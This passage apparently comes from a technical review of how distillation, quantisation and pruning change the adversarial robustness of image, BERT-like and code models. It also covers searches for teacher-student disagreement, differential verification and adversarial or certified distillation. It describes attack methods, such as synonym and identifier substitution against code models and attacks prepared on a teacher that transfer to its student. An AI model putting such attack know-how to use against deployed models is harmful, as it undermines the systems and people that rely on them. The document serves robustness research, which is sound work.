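Students with the same architecture and size can also differ widely in robustness depending on what they learn from. In their *MoEKD* tests, Awal and colleagues replaced the single teacher with ten specialists, each fine-tuned for one group of vulnerabilities. For each function, a separate model chose two specialists, and the student learned from their combined logits. For an AVATAR-sized student of GraphCodeBERT, this lowered ALERT's success rate from 78 to 50 per cent and WIR-Random's from 83 to 55. The rate fell in all twelve combinations of architecture, base model and attack, although some reductions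 were only 5 to 8 points. Clean accuracy also rose, from 58 to 62 per cent in the GraphCodeBERT example.

*What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?*, by Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, compares BERT-like models with their distilled and pruned versions. It reports that the compressed models were significantly less robust than the originals on adversarial test sets, despite similar performance on familiar data. A fixed test set makes models easy to compare because they all get the same hard examples, but it does not search for each model's weak points.

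### Are quantised models more robust?

Quantisation produced the most surprising result in the BERT tests. When Xu and colleagues rounded the finished teacher to 8 bits, its accuracy under attack rose from 8.1 to 40.2 per cent. The attack turned about half of the rounded model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 90 per cent of the teacher's.

Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, meaning that it removes details the model had fitted too closely to its training data. They then trained the 8-bit model further:

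| 8-bit version of BERT | Clean accuracy | Probability loyalty | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded after training | 80.7% | 80.8 | 40.2% |
| Rounded, then trained on labels | 82.9% | 84.8 | 7.1% |
| Rounded, then distilled from the teacher | 84.1% | 93.9 | 7.5% |
| Trained with simulated rounding | 83.4% | 88.2 | 6.8% |

The gain disappeared even though the models still used 8 bits, so low precision alone does not protect a model. The researchers think further training let the model overfit again. Rounding after distillation also raised the after-attack accuracy of two other compressed versions of BERT, to 38.4 and 36.5 per cent.

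The other possibility is that rounding hindered the attack's search more than it helped the model. A black-box attack relies on small changes in confidence to identify promising replacements. Suppose three successive synonym replacements lower the unrounded model's probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.65 and 0.45. If the rounded model's probability stays at 0.90 after the first two and drops to 0.45 only after the third, the attacker has no reason to keep the first two. The same three replacements work against both models, but the attack is much less likely to find them in the rounded one.

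The rounded model's low probability loyalty shows that its confidence had changed considerably, which fits either explanation. To distinguish between the two, researchers could give the rounded model the altered texts that fooled the teacher. Every text that fools both is an adversarial example that the direct attack could have found. If the teacher's altered texts fooled the rounded model much more often than the direct attack did, the apparent robustness would be mostly a failure of the search. Xu and colleagues do not report this test, so the 40.2 per cent shows resistance to TextFooler but not necessarily to a better attack.

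Evidence from image models raises the same doubt. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed experiments on networks that had not been trained to resist attacks and found contradictory results for both quantisation and pruning. The two studies in which pruning improved robustness had more extensive evidence than those in which it reduced robustness. But neither reported results for projected gradient descent, a strong attack that uses the network's own gradients to take many small steps towards an error. In one study that did use this attack, both the pruned and the original network failed.

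In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared twelve code-writing language models of 350 million to 33 billion weights with their quantised copies. They altered the instructions for programming problems by capitalising up to five random letters, replacing some words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. They then measured how far each model's share of correct programs fell.

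The quantised copy lost less in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.6 per cent), the original lost less in 54 (42.9 per cent), and 7 were ties. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that quantisation often improves robustness. But if each untied comparison were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 65 to 54 would occur about a third of the time. Some comparisons also reuse the same problems with stricter tests, which further weakens the evidence for an overall advantage.

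Quantisation tended to make models of 1 to 3 billion weights more robust and those above 7 billion less robust. There were many exceptions, and on one benchmark the unquantised Llama models did better in 15 of 18 comparisons across all sizes.

Fang and colleagues change each prompt once, at random, and call this an adversarial attack. They don't use the model's answers to search for the most damaging change. This is a reasonable test of whether a model copes with untidy or reworded instructions, but not of how it would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. When Awal and colleagues did search for damaging changes, quantised code models were more robust than their originals in only 22 per cent of comparisons, although most of those models classified code rather than writing it.

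These results show that a quantised copy can respond to an attack very differently from its original, even though their weights were nearly identical at the start. They do not support a general claim that quantisation makes models more or less robust.

### Weaknesses that students inherit

The attacks described so far search for errors in each model separately, so they show how easily each one fails but not whether teacher and student fail on the same inputs. Ojha and colleagues tested for shared failures in image networks trained on ImageNet. They used the teacher's gradients to alter the pixels of 5,000 test images in repeated small steps, which fooled the teacher on about 85 per cent of them. They then showed only the images that had fooled the teacher to two students of the same architecture, one distilled from that teacher and one trained on labels.

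With a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students, the altered images fooled the student trained on labels 44.2 per cent of the time and the distilled students 48 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the distillation method. The distilled students had acquired some of the teacher's particular weaknesses, even though their training used neither the altered images nor the teacher's gradients. The same pattern appeared with a VGG-19 teacher and either a smaller VGG or a ResNet-18 as the student.

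The distilled student's fooling rate is 4 to 8 points higher than that of the student trained on labels, and only this difference is evidence that it copied this teacher. Without that control, a fooling rate of about 50 per cent would look like strong inheritance.

Ojha and colleagues also tested the VGG students on adversarial images made for an unrelated ResNet-18. These images fooled the distilled and label-trained students about equally often, so the distilled students' extra weakness was specific to attacks on their teacher and did not make them easier to fool in general. The extra weakness was absent when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet-18, which suggests that students inherit less from teachers with very different architectures.

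An attacker with access to a teacher can therefore prepare images that will often fool its student, without querying the student. But the experiment does not measure how well the students resist attacks aimed directly at them. A student could inherit some of its teacher's weak points and have many more of its own. Researchers could test whether this explains the fragile code models by giving each student the renamed functions that fooled its teacher, doing the same with a control trained on labels, and comparing both results with direct attacks.

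## Searching for disagreement directly and training students to keep robustness

An attack on a student looks for inputs that the student gets wrong, but its teacher may get them wrong in the same way. If an altered photograph of a cat makes both models answer "dog", the attack has worked, but the student has copied its teacher correctly. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, ran ordinary attacks on three compressed models that recognise MNIST digits. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 adversarial examples made a compressed model and its original give different answers. A search for disagreement has to run both models on each candidate input and compare their outputs.

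### Adversarial disagreement examples

Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, define what such a search should find. An input x is an adversarial disagreement example if teacher and student give the same answer on x but different answers on some input x′ within a distance ε of it:

c_T(x) = c_S(x), and c_T(x′) ≠ c_S(x′) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here c_T and c_S are the top answers of the teacher and the student. The definition does not use the correct label, so a case where only the teacher is wrong counts as much as one where only the student is wrong.

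Lamb and colleagues compare the models' confidence using relative calibration, which is how closely the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A student is an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator around an input x if no class probability differs between the two models by more than δ anywhere within distance ε of x.

Suppose each input is a single number x and there are two classes, A and B. The logit for A minus the logit for B is x for the teacher and 2x − 1 for the student.

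| Input | Teacher's lead for A | Student's lead for A | Teacher's probability of A | Student's probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.149 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.646 | 0.550 | 0.096 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.068 |

The models have identical outputs at x = 1. If ε is 0.6, the neighbourhood runs from 0.4 to 1.6. Below 0.5, the student answers B while the teacher still answers A, so x = 1 is an adversarial disagreement example. The largest gap in the neighbourhood is 0.149, which is the smallest δ for which the student is a faithful imitator there.

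### Bounding the gap over a whole neighbourhood

An image has far too many neighbours to check one by one, so a search can give only a lower bound on the largest gap. In the example, a search that stopped at 0.6 would find a gap of 0.096 and miss the disagreement. Verification gives an upper bound, which the gap provably can't exceed.

Lamb and colleagues calculate the range of each model's probabilities over the neighbourhood separately. In the example, the teacher's probability of A lies between 0.599 and 0.832 and the student's between 0.450 and 0.900, so the gap can't exceed 0.832 − 0.450 = 0.382. This bound is much larger than the true maximum gap of 0.149 because it compares the teacher's output at 1.6 with the student's output at 0.4.

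Differential verification avoids this by tracking the difference between the two networks through the calculation. The student's lead minus the teacher's is x − 1, which stays between −0.6 and 0.6. With two classes, a probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the lead, so the two networks' probabilities can't differ by more than 0.15. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) made this approach more precise and many orders of magnitude faster. The approach requires networks with similar structures, so it suits quantised copies better than students with a new architecture.

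Many real networks add another source of error by using the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's input can lie between −0.2 and 2.2, a verifier may replace ReLU with a straight line above it, from 0 at −0.2 to 2.2 at 2.2. At an input of zero, that line allows an output of 0.18 when the true output is 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. A verifier can avoid them by treating the negative and positive cases separately, but 30 such neurons could require checking about a billion combinations.

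Lamb and colleagues trained teachers to resist attacks, then distilled smaller students from them in the ordinary way, on unaltered images. The table shows how closely the students matched their teachers when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to the given amount. Agreement is the share of test images on which the models agreed and a search found no disagreement nearby. Gaps are averaged over test images.

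| Images | Largest pixel change | Agreement | Largest gap found | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.025 | 96.3% | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 90.2% | 0.106 | 0.731 |
| MNIST digits | 0.2 | 68.7% | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.031 | 76.4% | 0.155 | 0.617 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.016 | 60.0% | 0.282 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 42.0% | 0.388 | 0.983 |

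On digits, agreement fell by almost 28 points between the smallest and largest changes. The CIFAR-10 figures are less informative. The teacher was only 63 per cent accurate, so some of the disagreement probably occurs on unaltered images. Every agreement figure is also a whole number, which suggests the test used about 100 images.

The verified bounds are useful only for small changes. A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 0.983 or 0.999 guarantees almost nothing. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks, larger changes and more complicated images need better methods.

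How large a network can be verified depends on the size of the change and on how the developers trained it. The networks in these tests are small, with fully connected layers for digits and clothing and a few convolutional layers for photographs. Exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with network size (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), so for language models with billions of weights, searching for disagreements is much more realistic than proving there are none.

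### Test generators for compressed image models

Software-testing researchers have built tools that search for disagreements using only the models' outputs. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a quantised model's decision boundary lies very close to the original's. The two models disagree mainly in the thin strip between the boundaries, where both have low confidence. DiffChaser uses a genetic algorithm to combine and alter images until a model's top two classes are nearly tied, then checks whether the models disagree.

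When the researchers shortened all the weights of three small networks from 32 to 16 bits, DiffChaser found a disagreement near every one of 100 starting images. Even when they shortened only a random 1 per cent of the weights, it found one near 82 to 95 per cent of the images.

In their most useful test, they converted the networks to the formats that Android and Apple phones use, with quantisation and, as a control, without it. In the Android format, conversion alone produced disagreements for 4 to 18 per cent of starting images, and conversion with 8-bit quantisation did so for 98 to 100 per cent. In Apple's format, the figures were 85 to 100 per cent without quantisation and 90 to 100 per cent with it. Quantisation clearly caused most of the disagreements in the Android test, but differences in software or hardware could explain nearly all of those in the Apple test, so the Apple results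 are hardly evidence about quantisation.

Tian and colleagues built a faster tool, DFLARE. It repeatedly alters an image by adding noise, blurring it or changing random pixels, and keeps alterations that widen the gap in confidence between the two models or produce new outputs. It found a disagreement for every starting image in all 21 pairs of original and compressed models, after running both models on an average of 25 altered images.

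A benchmark may reveal little about how differently two models can behave. An image network and its 8-bit copy both had an accuracy of 91.20 per cent and disagreed on only 62 of 10,000 test images. Starting from each of 500 images on which the two agreed, DFLARE found a disagreement in about 30 attempts on average. Of the three distilled students, only one was about as accurate as its teacher, with 87.59 per cent against the teacher's 87.48. DFLARE needed about 6 attempts to find a disagreement between that student and its teacher, compared with 26 for a quantised copy of the same teacher, although the quantised copy's accuracy was slightly further from the teacher's.

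A success rate of 100 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that two networks differ seriously, because almost any two networks that differ at all will disagree on some input. DFLARE also sets no limit on the total change to an image, so some of the altered images may be too degraded to matter. The number of attempts DFLARE needs is more informative. Tian and colleagues checked this by altering between 10 and 50 per cent of a network's weights at random. The more weights they altered, the fewer attempts DFLARE needed, with a correlation of about −0.97 in each of three networks.

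They then made 13 compressed copies of one network by pruning a different layer in each. The original was 86.34 per cent accurate and the copies were between 86.24 and 86.37 per cent, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer any of them on accuracy. But DFLARE needed many more attempts to find disagreements when the pruned layer was near the network's output than when it was near the input. The comparison would be stronger with a baseline for ordinary variation, such as the number of attempts needed to find disagreements between two uncompressed networks from different training runs.

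Tian and colleagues also tried to repair the compressed models. Using the disagreements DFLARE had found, they trained a small additional classifier to predict the original model's answer from the compressed model's probabilities. The classifier corrected 33 per cent of disagreements on average but created new ones on 4 per cent of the images where the models had agreed. When they ran DFLARE again on six repaired models, it still succeeded every time, though it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many attempts.

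### Distillation on altered inputs

Adversarial distillation tries to prevent the gap during training. At each step, an attack alters the training image to mislead the current student, and the student then learns from the altered image. The first widely used version, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD, 2020), has a loss of this form:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, q(x)) + α · T² · KL(p(x) ‖ q(x_adv))

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, x_adv is the altered image, and the other symbols are defined as in ordinary distillation. One term trains the student on the true label of the unaltered image. The other trains it to give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one.

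That target does not require the student to copy its teacher faithfully. In the one-dimensional example, an attack moves x from 1 to 0.4. ARD trains the student to keep its probability of A at 0.731, but the teacher's own probability at 0.4 is 0.599. A student that met the target perfectly would resist the attack better than its teacher, and their probabilities at 0.4 would differ by 0.13.

Lamb and colleagues therefore propose faithful distillation, which shows the altered image to both models. The attack searches for the alteration that makes their outputs differ most, and training then reduces that difference. In the example, the student's target at 0.4 would be 0.599. If the teacher's output hardly changes under attack, the two methods give the student almost the same target.

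The table gives agreement with the teacher after pixel changes of up to 0.2 for digits and 0.031 for the other images. RSLAD is a variant of ARD that replaces the true labels with the teacher's probabilities.

| Images | Ordinary distillation | ARD | RSLAD | Faithful distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 68.7% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 76.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
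| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 71.0% |

Every method that trained on altered images closed much of the gap. The evidence that faithful distillation is the best of them is weaker. On clothing images, RSLAD had higher agreement and a smaller average gap under attack (0.081 against 0.089), while faithful distillation had the lower verified bound (0.322 against 0.341). Lamb and colleagues give more weight to the bound because it does not depend on the choice of attack. But the true gap is between 0.081 and 0.341 for RSLAD and between 0.089 and 0.322 for faithful distillation, so we cannot tell from these figures which student is closer to the teacher.

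### Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student. They used RSLAD to train the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 under different teachers, all wide versions of ResNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Overfitting is how many points the student's accuracy under a simpler attack fell between its best epoch and its last.

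| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy under attack | Student's accuracy under attack | Student's overfitting | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 | 98.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 | 67.7% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 | 19.9% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 | 14.9% |

The most robust teacher produced a student 8 points weaker than the least robust teacher did. Lee and Chung chose these four teachers to represent some that help students and others that harm them, so the table shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

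The difference in size between teacher and student, which earlier researchers blamed for weak students, can't be the whole explanation. The smallest of these teachers, WRN-28-10, produced the weakest student, while the much larger WRN-70-16 produced a good one.

Lee and Chung point instead to the last column, which gives the share of alterations made to mislead the student that also affect the teacher. If an alteration doesn't affect the teacher, the teacher remains almost certain of the right class, so its probabilities are nearly the same as a plain label and the student loses the benefit of softer targets. As they mixed more of the true label into a good teacher's outputs, the student's predictions under attack became less stable and it overfitted more. This is better evidence than the correlation across teachers, because only the targets changed. They propose giving less weight to images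 whose alterations don't affect the teacher, and this consistently improved students' robustness.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) offers a deeper explanation. Lee and Chung trained 60 copies of each of four architectures, using six training methods and ten random seeds. Under attack, all 60 copies of the small MobileNet-V2 misclassified the same 8,979 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. A larger network can therefore learn to classify robustly many images that a small student can't.

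What happens on those images depends on the teacher's confidence. Let z be the student's lead for the correct class in a two-class problem, s the teacher's probability for that class, and σ the function that turns a lead into a probability. The slope of the distillation loss is

dL/dz = σ(z) − s

A student that can't use the relevant feature of the image starts with z = 0 and σ(z) = 0.5. If the teacher is also unsure, with s = 0.5, the slope is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If s is 0.99, the slope is −0.49, so training pushes the student to raise z, which it can do only by memorising accidental details of that image. Lee and Chung prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that this memorised noise eventually overpowers the robust features the student has learned.

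The proof assumes that the student can't detect some features at all, which is probably untrue of real students. An experiment with teachers and students of the same architecture gives more direct evidence that overfitting plays a role. A teacher from the epoch with the best robustness reduced the student's overfitting, while one from the last epoch, after the teacher had overfitted, made it worse. In tests on real images, the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was also a strong indicator of the student's robustness. When choosing a teacher, a developer should therefore consider both its robustness to attacks and its uncertainty on images that the student can't learn.

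### Students with certified robustness

A network that resists known attacks may still fail against a better one. Certified training aims to produce networks for which a verifier can prove that the answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. It often uses interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. This is fast, but the bounds can be much too wide. If x lies between 0.4 and 1.6, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1.2 and 1.2, although the answer is always 0. Networks trained to keep these intervals narrow are easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

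De Palma used distillation to recover some of that accuracy. The teachers had trained on adversarial examples, so they were accurate and resisted attacks but were hard to verify. The students learned to match their teachers' activations just before the output layer while keeping their own intervals narrow. This significantly improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness, and the students had much higher certified robustness than their teachers.

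Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead train the student on the teacher's output probabilities. As in ARD, the student is trained to give an altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and a separate loss term narrows the intervals. Under the same conditions, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over matching activations.

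Neither method has yet shown that a compressed student can keep a large teacher's robustness, because both use the same architecture for teacher and student. Their certificates also cover only the student. If a verifier proves that both models correctly classify every input in a neighbourhood of an image, the models must agree there. But verifiers usually can't prove this for an adversarially trained teacher in a reasonable time, so certifying the student doesn't guarantee that it agrees with the teacher.

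### A robust student may not be a faithful one

A student that faithfully copies a robust teacher is also robust, but a student can be robust without copying its teacher faithfully. Suppose an alteration to a photograph of a car changes the teacher's answer, while the student answers "car" however the photograph is altered. The student is more robust on that photograph, and therefore disagrees with its teacher. Any robustness a student has beyond its teacher's produces such disagreements.

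The gap between two models' accuracies under attack therefore sets a minimum for their disagreement, as the gap between their clean accuracies does. The most robust teacher in Lee and Chung's table withstood attacks on 73.7 per cent of images, and its student on 44.1 per cent. So on at least 29.6 per cent of images, some version of the image fools the student while the teacher is almost certainly still right. For the least robust teacher and its student, the minimum is only 4.7 per cent, but the true figure could be much higher if the two models are vulnerable on different images.

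In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the most robust student was not always the most faithful. On digits, RSLAD produced the student with the highest accuracy under attack, but the student trained with faithful distillation agreed with the teacher more often at four of the five sizes of change. The differences were at most 1.2 points.

*PIONEER* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), like MORPH, addresses the fragility of compressed student models of code. The same relative gain in after-attack accuracy can leave very different risks, depending on the starting accuracy. For example, a gain of 87.5 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 37.5 per cent or from 40 to 75 per cent. Either would be a large improvement, but it would not show whether the student gives the same answers as its teacher on the altered code.
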